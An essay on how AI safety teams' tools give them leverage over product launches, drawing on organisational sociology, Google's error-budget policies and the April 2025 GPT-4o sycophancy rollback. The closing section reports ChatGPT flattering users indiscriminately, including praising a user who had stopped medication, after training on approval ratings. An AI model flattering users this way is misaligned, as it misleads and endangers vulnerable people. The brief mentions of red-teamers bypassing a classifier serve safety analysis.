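# Shared safety tools as a source of influence for safety teams in AI companies

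## Safety teams' tools and the power that comes from being needed

Companies that build large AI models usually employ safety teams, whose researchers and engineers find out what harm a model could do and work to make it less likely. Besides doing research and giving advice, these teams build tools that others in the company rely on, such as test suites, filters for dangerous requests, and software for enforcing the rules on what customers may do with a product. Product and research teams need several of these tools before they can release anything. Sociologists have found in other workplaces that even a group low in the hierarchy can gain a good deal of power if its colleagues cannot work without it. It is much less clear whether AI safety teams gain such power, or whether it would be enough to delay a release the rest of the company wants.

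In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company has announced a release date for its new model. The model is good enough at biology that company policy forbids releasing it without a misuse classifier, a smaller model that reads each request and blocks those asking for help with, for example, growing a pathogen. Eight people on the safety team built the classifier and run it. Nine days before the release, it still blocks one in thirty harmless questions from students, and an outside tester got past it in an afternoon. The team's lead thinks it needs another three weeks.

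The lead gets the three weeks only if the head of product moves the launch date. The head of product could instead keep the 14th by shipping with the classifier set to block less, with last year's version, or with biology questions switched off, or by lending the safety team ten engineers. If none of those works, the chief executive can waive the policy. In each of these cases, the company ships on time even though it needed the safety team.

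When people say that a safety team "blocked" or "failed to block" a launch, they often mix up what the tool did (it let an attacker through), the company's rule about the tool (no release without a classifier) and who made the decision.

### Four kinds of tool

An evaluation platform is software that runs a model through large sets of questions and tasks and scores the results. Some tests check whether the model refuses requests it should refuse. Others check whether it can do something dangerous, such as finding security holes in other people's software. Researchers run the tests on checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model partway through training, then on the version they hope to release, and again whenever someone changes the model afterwards. Research teams use the scores to choose between training runs, so they would notice an outage the same day, though customers would not notice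 it. The company decides separately how to treat a bad score. Using the same software, it may only report the number, or it may make the test launch-blocking, so that a model that fails is not released unless someone senior overrides the result.

A misuse classifier screens requests, answers or both in the live product. Before release, the safety team has to train it on examples of abuse and on innocent questions that look similar, then choose a threshold. A strict setting stops more abuse but annoys more of the honest users. Engineers can build the product to fail closed, meaning that no answer goes out unless the classifier has passed it, so every customer would notice an outage within seconds. Or they can let it fail open, meaning that answers go out unfiltered while the classifier is down, so only people watching the monitoring screens and, eventually, abusers would notice. That choice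 may well belong to product engineers, and it largely determines how much anyone depends on the classifier from minute to minute.

Red-teaming means attacking a system as a hostile or careless user would, to find out what goes wrong. The attackers may be employees, hired outsiders or other AI models. They tend to deliver specific findings rather than scores, such as a transcript of a trick that gets the model to explain a procedure it shouldn't. They need something close to the finished model, so much of their work falls in the last weeks before release, when the schedule has the least slack. If red-teaming stopped, the person drafting the model's public safety documentation would notice, but it could be months before anyone else did, when a customer or journalist found a flaw that red-teaming could have caught.

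Policy tooling automatically applies the written rules on what customers may do. It labels content, limits or suspends accounts, and sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer. The team sets it up before release because a new product tends to need new rules. A voice feature, for example, raises questions about imitating real people. The tooling then runs for as long as the product does. If it broke down, reviewers would notice first because undecided cases would pile up, and customer support and the company's lawyers would hear about it soon after.

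How quickly people would miss a safety tool depends little on how much danger it prevents. A red team might find a model's worst flaw and still be easier to do without on launch day than other safety teams.

### The tobacco factories

The best-known evidence that being needed can outweigh rank comes from French cigarette plants. The sociologist Michel Crozier began surveying the state tobacco monopoly's factories in 1956, working mainly through interviews. Musselin (2024) explains in *Michel Crozier* that Crozier made a point of listening to people at every level because he believed that even closely regulated workers keep some room for manoeuvre.

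*L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts* (Kuty, 1997) retells the case. The monopoly ran fourteen plants from a head office in Paris. In the workshops, 60 to 120 production workers, four in five of them women, operated the machines. About a dozen male maintenance workers repaired them. Foremen supervised the production workers. Rules covered nearly everything. Paris fixed the output norms, and seniority settled who took over a machine when someone was absent. The director had little choice even in hiring, because four-fifths of the production staff had to come from lists of people with a legal claim to state jobs.

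Crozier found a lot of suppressed conflict despite the detailed rules, and he traced it to the one event they could not settle, a machine breaking down. Only maintenance workers had the right to repair machines, and they defended it even when a foreman could have made the adjustment himself. They had hidden the machine plans, and they taught each other the craft on the job. Management docked production workers' wages if they fell below 85 per cent of the norm, even when a breakdown was the cause. A slow repair could therefore reduce the wages of the woman at the machine, while the rule did not affect the pay of the man repairing it.

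The survey answers are consistent with this. Three-quarters of production workers said they got on well with the maintenance man who looked after their own machine, but fewer spoke well of maintenance workers in general, which Kuty reads as a sign of hostility they found hard to voice. The foremen and the maintenance workers disliked each other openly. Half of the maintenance workers were very critical of the foremen, and some of these saw no use for foremen at all. A third of the foremen would not answer a question about the maintenance workers' competence. Although the foremen were the superiors on paper, readers summed up the study by saying that the maintenance workers had the power in the factory.

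In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), Crozier argued from the case that no organisation manages to remove every source of uncertainty by writing rules. Whoever controls one of the remaining sources has power over the people it affects. This informal power "increases in direct ratio to its rarity", so it grows as such sources become fewer. Experts have the most power in heavily regulated organisations, as long as nobody can turn their own job into a routine.

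The comparison with an AI launch is weaker than it looks, because a launch has many sources of uncertainty. Computing capacity may fall short, a rival may release something better, or the model may be worse than its predecessor at something customers care about. A classifier that is not ready is one worry among many, whereas breakdowns were almost the only worry in the tobacco plants. The maintenance workers also had a monopoly by rule, which they protected by hiding the plans. A safety team usually has neither advantage. A product team may be free to build its own filter, and professional norms push the safety team to document its tools so that others can run and check them.

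A safety team's leverage also depends on who suffers from a delay. In the tobacco plants, production workers lost wages during delays, which gave them a strong reason to stay on good terms with the repairman. If a launch slips because a classifier is late, the delay hurts the product team somewhat, but the safety team may well get the blame. In that case, the product team would have leverage over the safety team.

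Even at their strongest, the maintenance workers had power over the shop floor but not over the plan, and the head office in Paris still set the norms. Crozier thought that privileges like theirs tend to lead to their own correction. People resent depending on a favoured group, and they press for more rules and more decisions at the top, the only remedy such an organisation has. Reform is often a way of removing local privileges. A safety team that held up several launches through its control of a tool might likewise be given a fixed number of days for testing, or see senior management move the tool to another department. Crozier was describing French public administration in the 1950s, and he said that some of the pattern was French, in particular the fear of face-to-face dependence. It is hard to say how much of this applies to a company a few years old.

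### Dependence as an equation

Two years before that book appeared, the American sociologist Richard Emerson had reduced the underlying idea to an equation. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or a group powerful without saying over whom. He treated power as "a property of the social relation" and defined it through dependence. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants something that B can grant or withhold. It falls as A finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere, counting whatever the alternative costs. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson's central proposition is that the one equals the other:

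Pab = Dba

Here Pab is A's power over B, and Dba is B's dependence on A. Each side usually needs something from the other, so the reverse also holds: Pba = Dab.

The product team (B) badly wants to ship, the company has made the safety team's classifier a condition of shipping, and nobody else has one ready. B's dependence on the safety team (A), Dba, is therefore high. But the safety team needs a computing budget, which product revenue pays for, and engineers to integrate the classifier. It also wants to be invited to the meetings where people settle the plan, so its dependence on the product team, Dab, may be nearly as high.

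Emerson called the difference, Pab minus Pba, A's power advantage, and the average of the two dependences the cohesion of the relation. Suppose, with made-up scores out of ten, that the product team's dependence is 9 and the safety team's is 8. The advantage is 1 and the cohesion is 8.5, so a break would hurt both teams badly and each can push the other hard. With scores of 2 and 1, the advantage is still 1 but the cohesion is only 1.5, and the two teams could more or less ignore each other. Emerson suggested that in a highly cohesive relation it may even make sense to say that the relation itself controls both parties. A safety team whose tools everyone uses is in much the same position, because it has gained influence over product groups but lost much of its freedom to refuse them.

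Power in this sense is a potential that shows only when A asks for something B would rather not give. If a safety team has never asked for a delay, its launch history would look the same whether it had a great deal of power or none.

Emerson also worked out what people do about a lopsided relation. If B is the more dependent party, he argued, exactly four changes can restore the balance, and each has an obvious counterpart in a launch:

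- B can come to want the thing less. The product team drops biology from the release and no longer needs the classifier.
- B can find another source. It trains a simpler filter of its own, buys one, or gets permission to launch without one. How long a team could hold up a launch by withholding a tool turns largely on how fast this can happen.
- A can come to want more of what B has to give. Emerson's example is status. The product team offers the safety lead a place on the launch committee, public credit and a share in the bonus for shipping on time.
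- A can lose its own alternatives. The product groups agree among themselves to insist on the same delivery terms, and the safety team has no friendlier customer left to turn to.

The offer of status is the most interesting of these for a safety team because it looks like success. The team has a seat on the committee and the product still needs its classifier as much as before, but the team now has something to lose if the launch slips.

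Emerson distinguished these changes from what he called cost reduction, in which a party changes its values so that meeting another's demands is less painful. This need not change the balance of power. A product team could easily come to take pride in safe releases, or a safety team could come to see meeting a tight deadline as a mark of professionalism. The theory doesn't predict which will happen. Emerson said that the choice among his four operations depends on the conditions of each case, and much of his evidence came from research on small groups.

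### Breweries, packaging factories and clinics

Crozier's factories all belonged to one unusual organisation. A team at the University of Alberta set out to discover whether the same was true of ordinary departments in ordinary firms. In a short 1989 memoir, *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson traces the project to a footnote in an American textbook mentioning that Crozier would soon publish a book arguing that power goes to those who can control areas of uncertainty. Hickson proposed to four colleagues that they develop the idea and test it.

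*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) shifted attention from bosses and subordinates to departments. Departments depend on one another because the organisation divides the work among them, and a department gains power by controlling what the others need to do their jobs. It gets that control through a combination of three conditions.

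The department copes with uncertainty by dealing with something unpredictable so that the others can carry on as though it were settled. It is central, in that many other departments may connect to its work (the literature calls this pervasiveness) and the final product may suffer quickly and badly if that work stops (immediacy). It is also hard to replace, inside the organisation or out.

Hinings, Hickson, Pennings and Schneck published their test in 1974. They studied seven firms, first small breweries and then packaging factories, because these had the same few, easily understood departments and so could be compared. Over 22 months, they gathered data by several methods. They measured uncertainty by how much conditions had varied in the past, assuming that a department whose inputs had varied widely and irregularly faced more that it could not foresee. No single condition tracked power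 closely, but together they did. Coping with uncertainty mattered most, followed by being hard to replace and then pervasiveness.

Later tests have partly supported the theory. Cohen and Lachman (1988) tested it again in 27 units of nine health clinics in Israel and found that coping with uncertainty and pervasiveness were again associated with power. Contrary to earlier results, being hard to replace had no significant effect once they controlled for those two conditions. They suggested that the way work flows through a clinic might explain the difference. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, surveyed and interviewed 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version, in which control over what others need changes how strongly the three conditions affect power. Ahituv and Carmi (2007) added information to the list of conditions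 and found that what a unit knows and passes on also affects its power, both directly and through the kind of work it does.

These studies all used small samples of settled workplaces and measured power over decisions in general. None looked at whether a department could stop something the organisation's leaders wanted. Still, the ranking suggests that being hard to replace is a less reliable source of power than coping with uncertainty. A safety team that hopes for influence because nobody else can run its classifier is relying on the less reliable source.

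If safety teams gain influence by reducing other groups' uncertainty, they can weaken that influence by delaying launches. A product group values a classifier team because the team's work lets it stop thinking about pathogens and plan its launch. When the safety team asks for three more weeks, the launch becomes less predictable. The team can probably do this occasionally without losing its standing. If it does so every time, it becomes another source of uncertainty, and the product groups have every reason to look for a substitute.

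Safety teams have an even harder time gaining influence from evaluations and red-teaming, because the most valuable result of this work is bad news, such as an unexpected dangerous ability. Such news adds to the uncertainty of the people planning the launch, but it reduces uncertainty for the executive who has to answer for the company if the model does harm.

### Why managers approve what they have not checked

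*Formal and Real Authority* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), a well-known economics paper, examines the executive's part in this. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A boss can have formal authority but lack real authority because she lacks information. If she knows the options, she picks the one she likes best, whatever the subordinate has proposed. If she doesn't, she might choose something worse than the proposal, so signing without checking is a sensible policy, provided that the subordinate's aims are close enough to her own.

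The paper gives the example of an overloaded boss, who has formal authority over more matters than she can study. Control over the ones she neglects passes to whoever has studied them. If an executive looks properly into one launch in ten, and the safety team knows the right answer nine times in ten, then the executive is uninformed and the team is informed in 81 per cent of launches (0.9 × 0.9). If she trusts the team, its recommendation becomes the decision in those cases. If she studied half of the launches, the figure would be 45 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate the paper's argument that a subordinate gains real authority as the boss becomes more overloaded. According to the paper, giving a subordinate more real authority also encourages initiative, but the boss loses some control.

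Aghion and Tirole also list urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, along with lenient rules, a reputation worth protecting and having several bosses. A rushed launch should therefore strengthen the people who know whether the model is safe, but it often seems not to. One reason is that the head of product is also making a proposal, to launch on the 14th, and knows much more than the executive about what a slip would cost. The overloaded boss in the paper hears from one well-informed person, whereas a chief executive nine days before a launch hears from two, who know about different things, and will probably lean towards whichever concern seems more pressing. That tends to favour the head of product, because a figure for lost revenue is easier to act on than a red-teamer's transcript of a single successful attack.

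Real authority also lasts only as long as the boss chooses not to override it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, started from the premise that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority sits only at the top. A boss can still delegate informally, by making a promise she has reason to keep because breaking it would hurt her later. Most launch rules inside companies look like promises of this kind, including Google's agreement to let a support team freeze releases of a service that fails too often. A launch-blocking evaluation binds a chief executive in the same way, for as long as the embarrassment, resignations or legal exposure from overriding it seem worse than the delay.

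The written rule therefore matters in a way that the sociology of the tobacco plants does not bring out. It leaves formal power at the top unchanged but changes who has to persuade someone to use it. Without the rule, a safety team that wants more time has to persuade someone to act, whereas with it the product team has to persuade someone to make an exception, in writing and perhaps with a name attached.

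### Two predictions

When it comes to a launch date, these theories support opposite expectations.

A shared tool may give a safety team influence over launch dates. The product group cannot ship without the tool, and executives cannot judge the tool without the team that built it. After a surprise or two, people start asking the safety team what date is realistic before they announce one. If this happens, there should be launches that were delayed because a classifier was late or a test result was bad. Some of those delays should have happened without a written rule requiring them, because a rule would make it unclear whether the tool or the rule caused the delay.

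The other possibility is that being needed ties the safety team to the launch date. Because the launch cannot happen without the team's classifier, the classifier gets a deadline, a project manager and a line on the launch plan. A team that was free to do research last year now has to deliver on time, and its standing depends on doing so. Whatever real authority it has ends when an executive overrides it. Signs of this would be testing periods that get shorter as releases become more frequent, thresholds that loosen in the final week, safety staff who report to the people whose launches they check, and senior people who hear objections and ship anyway.

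Both could be true of the same company, for different tools or in different years. An on-schedule launch with every safety tool in place fits either prediction, so it is weak evidence for both. Better evidence comes from launches where the tool was late, the result was bad, or someone on the safety team objected.

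## Google's error budgets: a support team with an agreed right to stop releases

Long before misuse classifiers existed, software companies had a similar conflict between the people who want to release something and the people who have to deal with the consequences. Google settled it by having developers agree in advance that the engineers who keep a service running can stop new releases when it has failed too often in recent weeks. The failures are pages that don't load, not a model helping someone with pathogens, but the case is useful because Google has described in unusual detail how a support team gained the power to delay releases.

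Google calls this work site reliability engineering, or SRE. Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), dates it to 2003, when Ben Treynor Sloss took charge of seven engineers and had them write software to do the chores that system administrators did by hand. A reliability team monitors a service, plans how many computers it needs and manages changes to it. The team also responds when the service breaks, even at night.

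Developers want this help and can't always get it. *How Google SRE and Developers Work Together* (Petoff and Leng, 2021) puts the group at more than 3,000 people, in one central organisation, but many Google services run without its support. A product group that wants support has to give up posts. Treynor Sloss said on Google's podcast that one more reliability engineer means one fewer developer. In Google's interview *In Conversation*, he claimed that one reliability engineer does the work of two developers, and said he had used the shortage of reliability engineers to avoid projects that were mostly routine operations. He founded the group, so he isn't neutral, but product groups do keep giving up posts for its support. In Emerson's terms, the two sides depend on each other, because the developers need a scarce skill and the reliability group needs the developers' posts.

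Companies needed their operations teams, but this did not give the teams a reliable way to slow a release. According to Google, operations teams traditionally protected themselves with launch reviews, which could grow to include a check for every problem that had ever caused an outage. Developers soon learned to have fewer "launches" and more "incremental updates", and to split products up so that fewer features needed a review.

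### How the budget works

A service-level objective is a target for how well a service should work over some period, for example that 99.9% of requests should succeed. The error budget is whatever the target leaves over:

error budget = (1 − target) × number of requests

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), an appendix to Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, gives the example of a service that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks. With a 99.9% success target, 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 of those requests may fail.

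The reliability target is deliberately below 100%. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of the 2016 book, users can't tell 99.99% from 99.999% on a phone that is only 99% reliable, and each further improvement may cost a hundred times as much as the one before. For a service earning $1 million, going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $900, so a company shouldn't spend more than that on it. Product managers set the target because it depends on what users will put up with. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than its business products because YouTube needed to change quickly.

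Suppose the service in Thurgood's example has failed 600 times in the past four weeks. Its success rate is 99.94%, and it has 400 failures left in its error budget. The developers can release a new version without convincing the reliability team that it is safe. If more than 200 of the failures came from a single incident, they have to write a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong, that includes at least one top-priority fix.

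After 1,100 failures, the success rate is 99.89% and the service is 100 failures over budget, so releases stop. The count covers only the preceding four weeks. If 300 of the failures happened on one afternoon and the count for the other days stays at 800, the service is back within its target once that afternoon is more than four weeks old.

### The sample policy

Thurgood wrote the policy for an imaginary mobile game whose developers release new server code every day and new versions of the app every week, and it covers both kinds of release. Once the service has exceeded its error budget, the team halts all changes, including changes to data, except security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority bugs, which Google labels P0.

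The developers' work during the freeze depends on why the service exceeded its error budget. If the cause was their own bug or procedural mistake, they have to work on reliability. If it was a company-wide network problem, or a service run by another team that has already frozen its own releases, they may keep building features. The freeze applies whatever the cause, so they still can't release those features until it ends.

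If the teams disagree about the calculation or what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides. The officer keeps formal authority but settles narrow questions, such as whether 1,100 failures is the right number or whether a change counts as a security fix, and doesn't have to weigh the launch against the risk.

The freeze ends when the service is back within its target, without anyone having to agree to it. Thurgood insists that the freeze isn't a punishment and that it "gives teams permission to focus exclusively on reliability". A developer whose feature is ready may hear that as a euphemism, but it could be true for an engineer who has wanted to fix an old bug for a year and never found the time.

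### Why developers accept it

Treynor Sloss attributed the group's authority to the product side choosing the target while nothing is at stake. When the service later misses the target, the reliability team is only enforcing what the developers asked for. He called the wait that follows "a physics problem". A product team could still argue, but it would be disputing a target it had chosen itself.

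With an error budget, the reliability team also doesn't have to argue with developers about testing. Developers know more about how well they have tested a feature, and they have every reason to sound confident. Under the old launch reviews, the operations team had to second-guess them. Now, as long as the service meets its target, Google's reliability engineers ask nothing about testing, and developers can launch whatever they want. This freedom is a large part of what they gain from the agreement, because careful developers can release faster than a checklist would have allowed.

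Treynor Sloss had not expected error budgets to change how developers behaved towards each other. A large service usually has several small development teams sharing one budget. A developer with a launch next week doesn't want a colleague's half-tested feature to use up the budget today, and will go to their common manager to insist on more testing. The manager can find out how good the testing was far more easily than the reliability team could.

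Error budgets work only with management's support. Google concedes that developers may not accept a halt for the rest of a quarter unless their own management orders it, and that they police themselves only if the reliability team can stop launches. Google's *SRE Team Lifecycles*, a chapter of the *Workbook*, recommends error budgets even to companies with no reliability engineers, provided that the company's leaders commit to following the policy. The power to delay releases therefore comes from the policy, which a company could adopt without a reliability team. Where there is such a team, developers have a reason to agree to the policy because they need the team's help. Google's *SRE Engagement Model*, also in the *Workbook*, lists an agreed budget among the ground rules for working with a reliability team, so developers who want the help also accept the freeze.

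### Refusing a service and handing it back

Reliability teams can also decline to run a service. Before taking one on, they carry out a Production Readiness Review, which Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* calls a prerequisite for accepting responsibility for the service. The review produces a list of problems, most of them for the developers to fix, though Google Cloud notes that some can wait until after the reliability team takes over.

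A team that has accepted a service can return it if it can't meet the target within an agreed limit on routine work. Google caps such work at half of a reliability engineer's time and sends the excess back to the developers, who then handle the alarms and repairs themselves. Treynor Sloss openly threatened developers with this. He told them that reliability engineers could move freely between teams, and that if a badly built service drove them away, he would let them move and return responsibility for the alarms to the developers.

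Petoff and Leng describe the usual steps before a reliability team gives a service back. The team proposes a plan, then asks senior leaders to declare a "code yellow", which puts the repair work ahead of all other projects. If the two sides still disagree, each takes the matter up its own management chain. The reliability team considers giving the service back only after that, and Leng said that things normally don't get that far.

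Unlike a freeze, handing a service back to its developers doesn't stop releases. They can keep releasing as they please, but they get woken up when the service breaks, so they bear the consequences of their own bad engineering.

Google has published two cases in which a reliability team stepped back, and neither was a clear success for the team. In one, two reliability teams had supported an important data pipeline for about ten years. The developers began building a replacement and put less and less effort into the old system, while its use kept growing. Communication broke down, and Google disbanded both reliability teams and gave the developers full responsibility for the pipeline. That ended the dispute over where to put engineering effort, but it also removed the teams that had been arguing for reliability.

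The other case involves a tool much like those that AI safety teams build. Google's Common Abuse Tool protected most of the company's products against abuse, and its developers often had to add new protections during an attack. The reliability team that supported them kept asking for more analysis of how each protection would affect the rest of the system. The two teams spent several years creating an infrastructure group on the developers' side that could take the reliability team's place, and reliability engineers taught its members how to run large services. The reliability team then no longer had to vet new features, and the features reached users much faster. A right to hold up changes can also delay safety measures, which is a good reason for the security-fix exemption in Thurgood's policy.

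### Exceptions and softer versions

The policy is less automatic in practice than in the sample. In *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) advised Google's cloud customers that a freeze is a drastic last resort. A company might instead raise the share of engineers' time spent on reliability from 5% to 50% until the service recovers, or pay for spare capacity. They also admitted that if one outage used up a month's budget in a day, the rule would require a month-long freeze, which "may not be acceptable".

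They suggested a "silver bullet", a strictly limited right for product managers to release a critical feature during a freeze, for example before a big conference. They said that using one should count as a failure and require a postmortem. They presented it as something a company could adopt and didn't report how often anyone at Google had used one. Treynor Sloss said in his interview that freezes themselves are very rare, also without giving a number. Freezes could be rare because developers police themselves well, or because teams find another way to avoid them.

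One such way is to loosen the target, which enlarges the budget. Google mentions, without apparent disapproval, that a team having trouble launching may do this. In the four-week example, moving from 99.9% to 99.8% would turn an overspend of 100 failures into 900 to spare. How firmly the advance agreement holds therefore depends on the procedure for changing it.

Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, worked through a gentler policy based on a document from a real Google reliability team. It has four thresholds:

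- An automatic alert tells the reliability engineers that the target is at risk.
- They conclude that they need help and bring in the developers.
- The 30-day budget runs out and nobody has found the cause, so the reliability team blocks releases.
- The 90-day budget runs out and the cause is still unknown, so the team asks executives for more engineers.

In one of Tipton and Bramley's scenarios, a faulty update to another system causes half of all requests to fail for an hour. The outage alone uses 70% of the 30-day budget, and background errors normally use 50%, so the two together overspend it. Releases would stop under Thurgood's policy, but under Tipton and Bramley's they continue if the reliability team judges that the problem is rare or adequately dealt with. Tipton and Bramley say their policy leans towards development speed. It also brings back the judgement that Treynor Sloss was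 glad to be rid of, because someone has to decide whether a cause is well enough understood.

Freezes can also do damage. If developers keep writing features that they can't release, the changes pile up and come out together. Hilton and colleagues said that Google expects unusually many failures in the week after a holiday freeze.

### How much of this carries over to AI safety

An error budget works only for failures that are common enough to count and mild enough to tolerate. Some failures that concern an AI safety team meet both conditions. In the hypothetical launch described earlier, the misuse classifier blocked one in thirty harmless questions from students. A company could set a target of one in two hundred, count the mistakes by sampling blocked requests, and agree on what happens when the classifier misses the target. But that budget would restrain the safety team, whose classifier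 makes the mistakes. A budget for spam and other routine abuse would be a better way to restrain the product group.

Counting failures is poorly suited to catastrophic misuse, and Google recognised early on that it had limits for its own worst failures too. Its 2016 chapter on risk compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. In the second case, the chapter supports taking the whole service down, however few people are affected. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) went further, stating that the company now needs "error budgets of zero" for privacy breaches and lost data. With a budget of zero, though, the count gives no warning, because it stays at zero until the first serious failure has already happened.

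A safety team therefore has to rely on tests, which are much weaker evidence than a month of real traffic. Suppose that red-teamers make 300 attempts to get past a classifier and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, this would still happen about one time in twenty, and an abuser who made 200 attempts would have an 87% chance of getting through at least once. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from each failure and share what works. *When SLOs Attack* (Desai, 2020) points out that ordinary reliability targets also assume independent requests, evenly spread errors and requests of equal importance, and that rules of thumb based on these targets fail when the assumptions are untrue.

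Counting the successful attacks that red-teamers find wouldn't solve the problem, because the number depends on how many testers the company hires and how hard they try. A product group could improve its score by paying for less testing. Thurgood's policy lets developers continue feature work when penetration testers, who are paid to attack a system, have used up the error budget, since no real user suffered. But for a misuse classifier, the errors that testers find are the ones that matter most before a launch.

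AI failures can also harm people who aren't customers. Product managers are sensible people to ask how many failed page loads customers will accept, because dissatisfied customers will leave, but the victims of an engineered pathogen may never have used the product. Handing back a service works as a threat because its developers then have to deal with its failures at night. If a safety team hands back a classifier, the product group gets some extra work and possibly an easier launch.

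AI companies can still adopt the practice of agreeing early on the measure and the consequence, as long as they can check the measure before anyone comes to harm. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a 2021 Google outage that shows what to look for. An automatic system that trims unused computing quotas received wrong figures about a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it notified nobody, and the cut then caused a major outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss call those weeks a hazard state, a condition in which nothing has failed yet but the wrong circumstances would lead to a loss. Google now looks for such states in its most complex systems, and Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) devote a chapter to the approach in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*.

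An AI company could write a similar rule that stops a launch if nobody has tested the classifier against the version of the model about to be released, or if a known way to bypass the classifier remains open. People can check both conditions before the launch, and a product group could agree to them months ahead, as it might agree to a capability threshold. The testing condition is the weak point because people choose how hard to test a classifier, and in the last week before a launch they will have reasons to choose an easy test, whereas Google's monitoring system counts failed requests automatically.

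## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: warnings without a test behind them

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that some of its testers had found slightly off, and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model had a fault that researchers call sycophancy, meaning that it agreed with users and praised them whether or not they deserved it. OpenAI had not agreed on a measure of sycophancy or a consequence for it, whereas Google's developers and reliability engineers agree on both a measure and a consequence before anything goes wrong.

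After the update, GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, could flatter users in dangerous ways. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT's reply began "I'm proud of you".

### What an update had to pass

A few days after the withdrawal, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described how the company reviewed updates to GPT-4o. OpenAI had made five major updates in under a year, each combining many small changes that staff had first tested separately. The combined model then went through several checks, only some of which could stop a launch.

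| Check | What OpenAI looked at | What a bad result meant |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | A sign that the model was less useful, with no stated power to block |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful to experienced model designers who talked to it | An opinion for whoever decided |
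| Safety evaluations for misuse | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user | Launch blocked |
| Safety evaluations for hallucination and deception | Whether the model invented facts or misled people | Mostly a record of progress over time |
| Small A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of real users who got the new version | Evidence for or against launching |

OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide, but did not specify whether a bad result would stop a launch. For its most advanced models, it added red-teaming and tests for severe dangers such as help with bioweapons.

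The blocking tests mostly covered users who want to hurt someone else. Sycophancy harms users who have done nothing wrong, so even a tester who recognized the problem had no blocking test to record it in.

### Version HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the internal events for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidates for the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. OpenAI kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and tried them on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

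HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for its vibe check. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway.

OpenAI describes a milder warning. It says some testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the formal feedback was vaguer than the discussion on Slack. But if the employees are right, the company had a specific warning and launched anyway. Both sides have an interest in their version, since OpenAI would rather have missed a vague hint than ignored a clear one, and staff whose advice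 the company rejected may remember it as clearer than it was. OpenAI concedes that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

The accounts also differ on when the vibe check happened. OpenAI lists it before the A/B test, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries put it afterwards. In their account, the testers were objecting to a version that had already won the A/B test.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. The company had expected a subtle change and made no formal announcement, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had improved intelligence and personality. Users complained at once. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt,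 the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to GG, a version from late March, but GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying, and GG was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

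### Why the user metrics prevailed

HH hadn't failed any test, so nobody at OpenAI had to override one to release it. OpenAI describes the decision as whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Under that framing, the burden was on the testers to justify a delay. They knew something the numbers didn't show, but a manager couldn't check a feeling that the model was off. The product side had figures, and the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

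The Model Behavior team had a great deal of influence over ChatGPT in the longer run, and had helped change it from a cautious robot into something more like a friend. But the team was in a weak position at the launch itself. In Emerson's terms, the product group hardly depended on the team, because the team had nothing to withhold and the update would work just as well without its approval.

The A/B results were also weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI trains its models to increase several reward signals, which are scores given to their answers. For this update, it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test looked at the same kind of rating. OpenAI had therefore trained the model partly to win users' approval and then tested whether it did, so a moderately sycophantic model could be expected to do well on both. OpenAI later concluded that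 its changes, each of which had seemed beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The testers were right about this update, but neither account reports how often they had disliked one that turned out to be fine. If they had doubts about every second update, the company could learn very little from one more doubt, and always deferring to them would have blocked about half its updates. Google's operations teams had a similar problem when they had to second-guess developers in launch reviews.

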